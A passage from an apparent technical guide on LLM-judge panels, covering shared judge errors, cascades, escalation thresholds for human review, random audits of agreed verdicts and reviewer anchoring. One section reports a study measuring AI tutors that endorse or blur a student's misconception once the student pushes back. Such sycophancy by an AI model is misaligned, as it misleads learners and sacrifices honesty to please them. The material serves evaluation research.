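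A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 judges questions from the same three language-inference collections that Kohli used, and the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, had 1.68.

Li, Yu and Li also show that the count depends on what the developer wants from the panel. Scoring each label as right or wrong treats all wrong labels alike, even if 30 people in 100 chose one of them and 10 chose the other. So they also measured how closely the spread of the judges' votes matched that of the human labels. By that standard, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the collection. When readers split six to four on a question, a developer therefore can't assume that the panel will split in a similar way.

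### What a review of the disagreements would find

Kohli reports the panel's accuracy for each possible split of its nine votes. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, leaving 29 errors. At least one judge disagreed on the other 681 items, where the majority was right 63.1% of the time, leaving 251 errors. The table groups the items by the number of votes for the winning label and shows what reviewers would find if they started with the most divided ones.

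| Votes for the winning label | Items | Panel errors | Error rate | Items read so far | Errors found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 168 | 89 | 53% | 168 | 89 |
| 6 | 176 | 68 | 39% | 344 | 157 |
| 7 | 159 | 56 | 35% | 503 | 213 |
| 8 | 178 | 38 | 21% | 681 | 251 |
| 9 | 319 | 29 | 9% | 1,000 | 280 |

Reviewing every item on which the judges disagree would find about 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%. But reviewers would have to read 681 items, more than two thirds of the total, and a random selection of that size would contain about 191 errors. Disagreement is more useful when reviewers can read fewer items. The 344 items on which the judges disagree most contain 157 errors, compared with about 96 in a random selection of the same size.

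In these figures, an error counts as found once a reviewer reads the item. A single reviewer will not always choose the label that most of the 100 people chose, so fewer errors would be corrected than found.

This rule misses the 29 errors on unanimous items. They make up 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts, whereas Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would be wrong if nine judges of this quality voted independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, including these 29. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, so a reviewer would have seen those items.

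Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong label. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The yield would differ on other material, because these were hard language-inference items rather than grades of style. Fewer than a fifth of them had 80% human agreement, and an easier set would probably have fewer disagreements to read and fewer errors to find. Kohli notes that the correlation between judges may also differ on open-ended tasks.

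The study's closest comparison is RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers. The panel was right on 92.7% of these items but had only 1.99 effective votes, because the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44. If two judges with that correlation are each wrong on 10% of pairs, the second will repeat about half of the first one's mistakes. A developer who relied on disagreement between the two judges in the sleep example could therefore miss about half of Judge 1's mistakes.

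### Confident errors that other judges repeat

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for shared errors in rubric grading, using material much closer to helpfulness and style. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, which covered assistants' replies, dialogues, essays and long answers. They checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had graded the same 84 items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer.

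The three language models would inevitably repeat some of JEV's errors, because they and JEV all tended to grade more harshly than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch allowed for this by calculating how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, which gave an expected rate of 50.3% for JEV. The language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by Decider, the other classifier-type judge, compared with an expected 47.9%.

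JEV and the language models make many of the same errors, even though JEV returns probabilities without writing anything and the language models reason before they answer. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors. Neither low confidence nor disagreement flags these shared errors, because JEV is confident and the other judges agree with it.

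How serious these shared errors are depends on whether the human raters agreed. Six of the seven sets had several raters per item, and the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors from those sets. In those cases, the judges may all have taken a side that some of the raters also took. The raters were unanimous on the other ten, so disagreement among them can't explain why the models repeated JEV's answer.

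Shared errors also limit how much accuracy a cascade can gain over using its stronger judge alone. Suppose a cheap judge grades 700 of 1,000 items and passes the other 300 to a stronger judge. The cascade can gain accuracy only on those of the 700 that the cheap judge gets right and the stronger judge would get wrong. There are few such items if the cheap judge also makes most of the stronger judge's errors.

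Rao and Callison-Burch replayed cascades on their recorded verdicts, with JEV first and one of the three language models second. The largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold on the same items they used to measure the gain. Taking a vote among the judges showed no clear advantage over the most accurate judge either. However, in the main test, a cascade matched the accuracy of the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of the nine datasets.

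### When the human vote may be the mistake

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, studied preferences between chatbot answers. They had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote from the user who had asked the question. The study was preregistered, meaning that Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. (They later dropped a sixth judge, and say so.)

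They first asked whether different judges would rank the nine competing systems as the voters did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may partly explain its poor result.

Han and Kim then tested whether the three cheapest judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite) shared errors. On the 2,351 pairs where all three picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent of one another, this would have happened 3.5% of the time.

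They warn against reading this as proof of shared error, because each pair has only one vote. If 15% of voters prefer the less popular answer, three perfect judges that always choose the more popular one would all oppose the vote on 15% of the pairs. The independence calculation would predict only 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3%. The judges would therefore appear to share a serious fault when they had none.

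The results for whole systems suggest that much of the 15.8% is this kind of noise. Each comparison between two systems combines many votes, so individual quirks average out. Voters clearly preferred one system in 23 of these pairs, and Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them. All three cheap judges were wrong together on only one.

The same uncertainty affects a result that Han and Kim cite from the Arena team, which runs the voting site. When twelve judges all chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Kohli's evidence for shared error is cleaner because each item has 100 human labels, but the task is less similar to grading helpfulness and style.

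Disagreement did work well as a warning about one judge, Luna, which reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 system pairs but was right on only seven. When Han and Kim accepted Luna's conclusion only if Haiku agreed, eight conclusions remained, of which seven were right, and the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite added no information, because they were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the other. A developer without human labels could not tell which of these two situations applied.

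Testing judges on items with known faults is one way to avoid depending on a single vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often judges jointly accept factual claims known to be corrupted, and sends risky "accept" verdicts to a check against evidence. For coherence, a developer could shuffle the sentences of some good answers and count how often the whole panel still gives them a high score.

### Disagreements that contain no mistake

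On open-ended dimensions, some disagreements reflect different priorities. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed substantially less on dimensions that require interpretation, such as cultural sensitivity and, in one category of prompts, helpfulness. Individual judges were still reasonably consistent with themselves, so randomness is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

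Cao and colleagues found that judges that pick different winners often agree on attributes such as warmth and directness. In the sleep example, both judges may rate Answer A as warmer and Answer B as shorter, and disagree only about which quality matters more. A reviewer who chooses B is then deciding for the developer that brevity matters more than warmth. If the same kind of disagreement recurs, stating that priority in the rubric or in the code that combines the scores would be cheaper than paying people to settle each case.

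### Choosing a judge for what it adds

Disagreement between judges still helps identify likely errors. In Kohli's data, the panel was wrong on 37% of the disputed items and 9% of the unanimous ones. But a developer who picks the most accurate judges may end up with several that are wrong on the same items.

For example, suppose Judge 1 makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 pairs of answers, and the developer can add one of two other judges (invented figures):

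| Second judge | Its mistakes | Mistakes it shares with Judge 1 | Disagreements to review | Judge 1's mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 120 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Less accurate | 200 | 30 | 240 | 70 |

The less accurate judge exposes more than three times as many of Judge 1's mistakes. It also gives reviewers four times as much to read, because many of the disagreements come from its own mistakes. Whether it is the better choice depends on the review budget.

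Li, Yu and Li found that less accurate models can also improve a panel's verdict. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In every case they tried, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of the variety in its errors by 25% to 56%. The models they removed had ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the accuracy gains might be smaller on new ones.

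Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, turn this idea into a procedure. They start with a small set of human-labelled items and a pool of candidate judges. For each panel $S$, they predict the human label from the pattern of the judges' verdicts. If the pattern is "A, A, B", for instance, the prediction is the average label of the earlier items with that pattern. The value of adding judge $j$ is the reduction in the squared error of the prediction:

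$$g(j \mid S) = R_S - R_{S \cup \{j\}}$$

where $R_S$ is the error with panel $S$ and $R_{S \cup \{j\}}$ is the error after adding the judge. A candidate that adds nothing to the current panel is a "copy", even if it comes from a different company. One that improves predictions in general is a "complement", and one that helps only on a particular kind of item is a "specialist". The procedure adds the most valuable judge, recalculates the value of the rest, and stops when no remaining candidate improves the prediction by more than a set amount. It then repeats the search within each kind of item to find specialists.

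This worked well on LLMBar, the set of adversarial pairs with a clear winner. The selected judges were right on 73.3% of items, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for the full panel of seven. They averaged about 3.5 calls per item, roughly half as many as the full panel. Much of the benefit came from sending different kinds of trap to different judges, which is possible because LLMBar labels its items by type. Ordinary user requests don't have such labels. The choice of specialists was also unstable, and even those that Zhu and colleagues list as typical appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data.

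They also ran a version of the copies test, adding four exact copies of one judge to the pool. The selected panel did not change, because the copies added nothing once the original was in it. But the squared error of a standard method that weights judges by their estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286, because it counted the same opinion several times.

On the two datasets closest to helpfulness and coherence, the procedure stopped after one judge. That judge was right 62.6% of the time on Chatbot Arena preferences, compared with 61.9% for the full panel of seven. The full panel also made worse predictions than the single judge on SummEval's ratings of summaries. Most of the candidates were small models, so a stronger pool might give a different result.

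Zhu and colleagues select judges that help to predict the human label. A panel chosen this way may be useless for flagging doubtful cases, because it may contain only one judge, and a single judge produces no disagreements. A developer who wants to direct human review should instead select a second judge by how many of the first judge's mistakes it exposes for each item reviewed. Counting the mistakes it misses requires human labels on items where the two judges agree.

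## Rules that send cases to human review

After choosing the judges, a developer needs a rule for which verdicts people will review. The simplest is to have a person review every case where the judges disagree. On a five-point scale, that can mean reviewing most of the answers, and it still misses cases where the judges make the same mistake.

### The parts of a rule

An escalation rule has five parts:

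- The signal is the measurement that marks a verdict as doubtful, such as the gap between two judges' scores.
- The threshold is the value of the signal at which a case goes to a person.
- The unit is what the person reviews. It may be a whole answer, one dimension of an answer or a batch of answers.
- The reviewing budget is the number of cases that people have time to read.
- The audit sample is a random selection that people read whatever the signal shows.

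A complete rule might require a person to rescore for coherence any answer on which the two judges' scores differ by two points or more, up to 200 answers a week, and also to score 50 answers drawn at random.

A fixed threshold sends more cases to review in some weeks than in others. If review time is fixed instead, reviewers can start with the largest gaps and stop when their time runs out, but the threshold then varies. Asking a reviewer to score only one criterion, such as coherence, saves less time than it might seem, because they still have to read the whole answer.

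### Ten answers and three thresholds

Suppose two judges score ten answers to the sleep question for coherence, from 1 to 5, and an answer needs a 4 to pass. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Any difference | Two points or more | Opposite sides of the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | | | |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | | | |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Send | | |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Send | | Send |
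| 5 | 3 | 3 | | | |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | Send | Send | |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | Send | Send | Send |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | Send | | |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | Send | | Send |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | | | |
| Total sent | | | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The best rule depends on how the developer will use the scores. If the scores only decide whether an answer passes, the third rule is the natural choice. It sends answers 4 and 9, where a single point decides the result, but not answer 6, which both judges fail. If the developer reports an average score, answer 6 matters more than answer 4, and the two-point rule makes better use of a reviewer's time. "Any difference" sends everything the other two rules send, plus answers 3 and 8, where the gap is small and doesn't affect the result.

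A change in one judge's severity affects all three rules. If an update lowered each of Judge 2's scores by a point, with 1 still the minimum, the rules would send eight, four and four answers to human review, respectively, even though the answers had not changed. A developer can avoid most of this effect by subtracting the average gap between the judges before comparing their scores.

None of the rules sends answer 2 to human review. If two of its steps are in the wrong order and a careful reader would give it a score of 2, both judges are wrong, and a person will review the answer only if it is in the audit sample.

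### An early rule for one judge

An early version of this idea needed only one judge. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, to 80 questions. The judge scored both answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. When ChatGPT was the judge, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 66 of the 80 questions.

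The researchers therefore ran the judge three times in each order, which gave six verdicts of win, tie or loss per question. They measured the variation with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the six runs that gave verdict $v$. Six identical verdicts give 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each verdict give the maximum, 1.10. The formula treats a tie as a separate category, not as a midpoint between winning and losing, so four wins, a tie and a loss (0.87) count as more doubtful than three wins and three losses.

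People then decided the 20% of questions with the highest entropy. With GPT-4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the 71.7% average for the individual annotators. But the majority vote of the same three annotators supplied both the human decisions and the answer key, so the 16 reviewed questions automatically counted as correct. The number of correct answers rose from 50 to 59, so GPT-4 had been wrong on nine of the 16. A random 16 would have contained about six errors, so selecting questions by entropy corrected about three more errors than random selection would have.

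Wang and colleagues, with ChatGPT as the judge, also tested selecting cases for human review at random and by entropy over repeated runs without swapping the answers. Selecting by entropy over both answer orders worked best, though it still misses stable biases such as a preference for longer answers.

### What reviewers found in the disagreements

Recent designs mostly send a case to human review when different judges disagree. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, used this rule in testing whether AI tutors stand by a correction when a student pushes back. The student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then applies pressure, for example by claiming that their notes support them or by pleading with the tutor not to call them wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both tutors and judges. A tutor's second reply counted as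 sycophantic if it endorsed or blurred the misconception. Although whether the student is mistaken is a question of fact, the grading is partly subjective because whether a warm, hedged reply still amounts to a correction depends on how the reader takes its tone.

The judges disagreed on 530 of 4,529 replies, or 11.7%. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 themselves and labelled 520 sycophantic and 10 acceptable.

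Claude flagged 634 replies and GPT-5.2 only 120, so in at least 514 of their 530 disagreements, Claude flagged a reply that GPT-5.2 passed. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, but it also passed most of Claude's failing replies, so general leniency probably explains more of the gap than self-preference does. The 530 reviews overturned fewer than 20 of Claude's verdicts. A developer who saw this pattern in the first 50 cases could have stopped, replaced GPT-5.2 or rewritten its instructions, and avoided most of the reading. Independent reviewers might have been more lenient than two researchers who had designed the test and regard such replies as a safety problem.

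However, the judge that people sided with on one task may not be right on the next. In Zhang (2026), *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, AI models worked out the laws of three unfamiliar worlds from descriptions of what happens there. A Claude judge and a GPT judge graded the results against written pass-or-fail criteria, including lists of banned words and numerical ranges for predictions. These criteria made the task much less subjective than judging tone. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict when the judges disagreed about the content of an answer.

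| World | Disagreements | Claude judge matched the person | GPT judge matched the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force produces speed, not acceleration | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Everything measurable shrinks by 1% a second | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the criteria differed between worlds. Still, a developer who dropped the Claude judge after the first world would have kept the worse judge for the second.

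In the third world, the GPT judge reported banned words that either weren't in the answer or weren't actually on the list. This happened in 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts. An ordinary text search would have checked for banned words better than either judge.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, used a larger panel on another fairly objective task. Six model judges from three companies assessed whether the web pages cited for 624 claims were relevant and supported the claims. The judges disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions (30%), and a person settled each one. In these cases, individual judges matched the person 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% of the time on support. At least one judge must be wrong whenever the panel disagrees, but the weak results on support show that none of the six could have replaced the reviewer.

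Many of the relevance disputes came from the prompt's wording. The judges had to decide whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims", which overlaps with the second question, so they often split over pages that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim. Relevance accounted for 263 of the 378 disputes, so a clearer criterion could have saved the reviewer much of the work.

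Requiring two dissenting judges instead of one would also have reduced the number of decisions sent to human review from 378 to about 210, because only one judge dissented in 44% of the disputes. This rule is safe only if the lone dissenters were usually wrong, which a developer can check by having people read a sample of those cases.

### Reviewing by the batch

Zhang's study also used the disagreement rate across a batch to decide whether to start human review. Before collecting the results, Zhang set a rule that a person would decide every disputed case, but only if the judges disagreed on more than 25% of the verdicts in a world. Zhang stored the rule in a file with a digital fingerprint so that any later change would be visible. Disagreement exceeded 25% in all three worlds.

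Zhang chose a 25% threshold to allow for random disagreement on borderline cases while still catching a systematic difference between the judges. Fixing the threshold in advance stops researchers from loosening it after they see how much work it creates. But a batch trigger creates a sharp cut-off. In a batch of 200 verdicts, 50 disagreements would lead to no review, but 51 would all go to a person.

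A rule that sends a batch to human review when two judges' disagreement exceeds a limit is useful for checking whether the judges and rubric suit a task. It is a poor way to find individual mistakes, because a batch below the limit may contain dozens. The problem is worse when both judges make the same mistake throughout a batch, because their disagreement falls and the batch becomes less likely to reach a person.

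### Auditing the cases on which judges agree

Kasneci and Kasneci also reviewed a random sample of 100 replies on which the judges agreed. Two were unusable. Of the other 98, they relabeled 10 from pass to sycophantic, an error rate of 10.2%. The judges agreed on nearly 4,000 replies, so if the sample is typical, about 400 sycophantic replies passed both judges. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 220 to 700. The disagreements may so far have revealed only slightly more than half of the replies that at least one judge wrongly passed.

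For a developer who already trusted Claude's verdicts, reading one of these 98 agreed cases changed the verdict about 10% of the time. Reading a disagreement would have changed it less than 4% of the time, even though the disagreements included 520 sycophantic replies.

Leung and colleagues had a person check all 870 unanimous decisions as well as the disputed ones. The paper describes the unanimous decisions as confirmed, although it also says that the reviewer corrected errors. A better result than in the tutor study would make sense, because six judges have more chances than two to produce a dissent, and it is easier to settle whether a web page contains a particular fact than whether a polite reply has given in. Zhang reviewed only the disagreements, so we can't tell from the physics results how often the two judges agreed but were wrong.

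The table compares the four designs.

| Study | What sends a case to a person | Cases sent | Subjectivity of the task | Agreed cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One judge's verdicts vary most across runs and orders | 16 of 80 (20%) | High | Not applicable (one judge) |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | Two judges disagree | 530 of 4,529 (12%) | Medium | 98 usable, 10 changed |
| Zhang | Two judges disagree in a batch with over 25% disagreement | 47 on content | Low | None |
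| Leung and colleagues | Any of six judges disagrees | 378 of 1,248 (30%) | Low | All 870 |

An audit is a cheaper check on the agreed cases than a larger panel. If a share $e$ of the agreed verdicts is wrong, the chance that a random audit of $n$ of them includes at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

If the error rate were 10%, as in the tutor study, an audit of 50 verdicts would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one error. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be only 39%. Finding no errors in 50 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 46 wrong verdicts among 800 agreements.

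These calculations only work if the sample is random. If reviewers choose agreed cases that look suspicious, they may well find more errors per hour, but they can't use the result to estimate how many remain.

### A third model before the person

Some developers add a stronger model between the judges and the reviewers, so that people read only the cases it can't settle. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) tried this on the files that control GitHub Actions, a service for automatically testing and releasing software. Four small open models checked 95 files against 30 criteria, answering yes, no or not applicable. Most criteria were technical, but a few required some judgement, such as whether the job names were clear.

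The researchers accepted an answer when at least three of the four models agreed on it, which happened in 1,862 of the 2,850 checks. They sent the other 988 to GPT-5, and its answer matched the leading one in 564 cases, which settled them. The remaining 424, or 43% of the cases sent to GPT-5, went to people.

The paper reports that the method reduced manual checking by 81%, but most of this saving came from leaving cases out of the later analysis. GPT-5 reduced the number of cases from 988 to 424, or by 57%. People reviewed 79 of those 424, and the researchers left out the other 345. The 81% figure is the difference between 424 and 79. A developer who needs a verdict on every item would still have to review all 424.

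It is also unclear how often GPT-5 was right. Abrokwah and Ghaleb report 87% agreement between GPT-5 and expert judgement on the 79 cases, but an accuracy of only 48% on 295 manually labelled checks. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so the 87% is weak support for letting a third model settle disputes.

About a fifth of the disagreements in the reviewed cases concerned inputs or conditions, where the models often marked a file down for lacking checks it didn't need. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of these disagreements before they reached GPT-5 or a person, as with the overlapping questions in the citation study.

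A third model is usually affordable. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 cost about 1.2 cents per judgement. A person paid $60 an hour costs $3 for a three-minute review. At those prices, the extra model would pay for itself if it correctly settled one case in a hundred.

The bigger problem is that the third model can be wrong. Suppose Judge 1 picks Answer A because it is longer, Judge 2 picks Answer B, which is better, and the third model also favors longer answers. A then wins by two votes to one, and the case never reaches a person who might have caught the error. An audit should therefore include cases that the third model settled, and it makes sense to sample these more heavily than the unanimous ones.

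A developer can also send the hardest cases straight to a person. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, give each item an uncertainty score, $U(x)$, and use two thresholds, $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$
\text{decision by} =
\begin{cases}
\text{a cheap model} & \text{if } U(x) \leq u_1 \\
\text{a reasoning model} & \text{if } u_1 < U(x) \leq u_2 \\
\text{a person} & \text{if } U(x) > u_2
\end{cases}
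$$

One method uses human labels to find the cheapest pair of thresholds that keeps a pessimistic estimate of the error rate within a chosen limit. On 500 mathematics problems, it cost 78.5% less than having people label everything, and the error rate was below 5%.

The method assumes that the reasoning model is more accurate than the cheaper one and that the human reviewer is right. Both assumptions are reasonable for mathematics but less secure for tone, where a reasoning model may only produce a longer justification for its preference and two reviewers may disagree. Zeng and colleagues tested the method only on tasks with answer keys.

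### A rule in a working business

There appear to be few published accounts of companies using such a rule when grading helpfulness or tone. The industry surveys show that many organisations use both model judges and human review, but not how they choose which cases people read.

A system at the online furniture retailer Wayfair comes close, although it judges product photographs. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system decides whether a photograph meets the 11 rules for a product's main image. Some rules are objective, such as showing no people, while others require judgement, such as making the product the main focus. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can check the photograph with or without extended reasoning.

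The researchers trained a small program on 6,550 human-labeled photographs to predict whether each version of the model would be right and whether both would fail. Photographs that both versions seem likely to get wrong go to a person. Unlike a rule based on disagreement, this rule can therefore send a case to review even when the two versions agree.

The researchers set the thresholds to keep human review below 20% on one set of photographs. On a separate test set of 1,405, the rule sent 21.7% to review, so a developer with a strict limit should aim below it. Both versions had failed on 51% of the photographs sent to review, compared with 21% of the whole test set. By those figures, the rule found about 155 of the 294 photographs on which both versions failed, while a random selection of the same size would have found about 64.

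Overall accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 68.0% for the less compute-intensive version alone. As in the 2023 study, the calculation counts every reviewed case as correct, so sending a random 21.7% of cases to people would have given about 75% accuracy. A much simpler rule, which sent photographs to people when the model's stated confidence was low, reached 82.0% with 20.0% reviewed. The trained program's clearer advantage was that it used less of the compute-intensive reasoning.

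The two versions were both wrong in 6% to 17% of cases on the five subjective rules, but never both wrong about the same photograph on the six objective ones. Two versions of one model probably share more errors than models from different companies would, and results on photographs may not carry over to conversations. Even so, the pattern suggests that a developer who grades several dimensions should take larger audit samples for the more subjective ones.

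## How people review the cases and how their verdicts correct the scores

On open-ended dimensions, a second reviewer might decide a case differently, although escalation rules usually treat the first reviewer's verdict as the right answer. Even a perfect reviewer corrects only the cases they read. A developer therefore needs a careful review procedure and a way to use the verdicts to correct the overall score.

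### How often reviewers agree

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on human review. In the benchmark, an AI agent spends a simulated workday in an organisation, and a model judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decides whether the agent passed a list of checks. Some checks are factual, such as whether the agent's figures match the records. Others depend on interpretation, such as whether a polite refusal to share a secret gave the secret away.

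People reviewed the judge's rulings on 953 checks, usually with two reviewers per check, and at first they couldn't see what the judge had decided. An Opus 5.5 judge had made about 15% of the rulings. Two reviewers agreed 90.4% of the time (kappa 0.61), while a reviewer and the judge agreed 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.71). A run passes only if it passes every check, and two reviewers reached the same verdict on whole runs 73.9% of the time. So if one person settles a disputed run, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that a second person would have reversed the result.

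The reviewers disagreed on 90 rulings at first, but on only 12 after they had seen the judge's rulings and discussed the cases. Many of the disagreements probably arose because one reviewer had missed something, although people also give way to more confident colleagues in a discussion.

Discussion helps separate a judge's errors from real differences of opinion. Suppose Judge 1 picks the long Answer A on the sleep question because "only A tells the reader to leave the bed". Answer B says so too, so reviewers can confirm the mistake by rereading it. But two careful reviewers may still prefer different answers. More reading won't settle that, so the developer should mark the case as contested and count it neither for nor against the judge.

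Reviewers are likely to disagree more often on the more subjective criteria. In CoworkerBench, two reviewers agreed 78.8% of the time on checks about keeping confidences and 91.3% of the time on the other checks.

### One reviewer, a majority or the whole spread

A majority vote corrects individual reviewers' mistakes, but it does little when readers are divided on the question. The table shows how often a majority would choose B as the better answer if reviewers were drawn at random from all readers.

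| Reviewers | 90% of readers prefer B | 60% of readers prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% |

With a six-to-four split, a developer who pays five people instead of one still records A about a third of the time.

Anthropic and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science both advise developers to check judges against people, and some benchmark teams have published their procedures for doing so. In *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, two reviewers independently label each of 160 cases to check how the team classified failures, and a third decides where they differ. With two possible labels, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but the third reviewer reads only 18% of the cases if nine in ten reviewers would choose the same label, and 48% if six in ten would. A separate audit checks the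 judge's scores.

For contested cases, the developer can keep every reviewer's vote instead of reducing them to one label. The judge then has to predict the split. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_v h_v \ln\frac{h_v}{j_v}$$

Here $h_v$ is the share of people who gave verdict $v$, and $j_v$ is the share of the judge's runs that gave it. If people prefer B by six to four and the judge picks B in nine runs out of ten, $D$ is 0.31. If the judge splits evenly, $D$ is 0.02, and if it matches the people exactly, $D$ is zero. If the judge never picks A, $D$ is infinite, so in practice the developer has to set a small minimum for every $j_v$.

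Recording a spread takes several reviewers per case, which makes sense when the developer wants to know about that case. For an average score over thousands of answers, the money goes further if one person reads each case. With a budget of $R$ readings and $k$ readings per case, the variance of the human average is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \sigma^2_{\text{readers}}}{R}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}$ is the variance between cases and $\sigma^2_{\text{readers}}$ is the variance between people who read the same case. It is smallest when $k$ is 1. A few cases still need a second reader, or the developer will not know how much reviewers disagree.

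### Blind review or the judge's verdict in view

Reviewers who can see the judge's reasons may work faster and notice things they would have missed, but they may also lean towards the judge's verdict. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes it as the pull of an initial value on later estimates, even when that value is uninformative. In the original MT-Bench study, people who had disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases after reading its judgement.

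Barres and colleagues recorded their reviewers' verdicts at three stages:

| Stage | Reviewer agrees with judge | Two reviewers agree | Rulings both overrule | Rulings they split on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 93.1% | 90.4% | 20 | 90 |
| After seeing the judge's rulings | 96.3% | 94.0% | 6 | 56 |
| After discussion | 97.2% | 98.7% | 20 | 12 |

Before seeing the judge's rulings, both reviewers had independently disagreed with the judge in 20 cases. Afterwards, both disagreed in only six. In about 14 cases, at least one reviewer had dropped a verdict that the other had reached independently. Some may have noticed a mistake, but two people are less likely than one to overlook the same thing, so seeing the ruling probably led some reviewers to abandon a correct verdict. Discussion brought the number back to 20, but these need not be the same 20 cases, because the reviewers also settled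 about 44 splits at this stage and will have settled some of them against the judge.

The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from seeing the judge's verdicts rather than from looking at the cases again. A better experiment would show the verdicts to a random half of the reviewers and deliberately make some of them wrong. Few such experiments seem to have been done on people who check model judges.

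Researchers have run similar experiments on models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five judges two summaries by the same language model, but labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional system. Compared with a blind test, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' choices towards the favoured label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, seven of eight models gave reliably lower scores when the prompt included information about earlier scores. People may react differently, but these results give a developer another reason to hide one judge's verdict from the next.

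It is sensible to save the reviewer's blind verdict before showing them the judge's reasons and letting them revise it. The developer should use the blind verdicts to estimate how often the judge is wrong, because the revised ones partly reflect the judge's opinion. The revised verdict may still be the better final label. Mixing disputed and agreed cases in one queue also helps, since reviewers who know that every case is disputed may start looking for faults.

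Blind review does not make up for a poor sample. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to check messages that software had flagged as hostile to a chatbot. One author then relabelled 107 items blind and agreed with Claude on 83% to 100%, depending on the task. But these items were the top rows of each list, not a random sample, and they covered only one of the eight categories of hostile language.

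### Why correcting only the disputed cases leaves a biased score

Suppose two model judges decide whether each of 1,000 answers is helpful enough to pass. They agree on 800 answers, passing 600 and failing 200. People review the 200 disputed answers and pass 100 of them. The developer replaces the disputed labels with the human verdicts and reports a pass rate of 700 in 1,000, or 70%.

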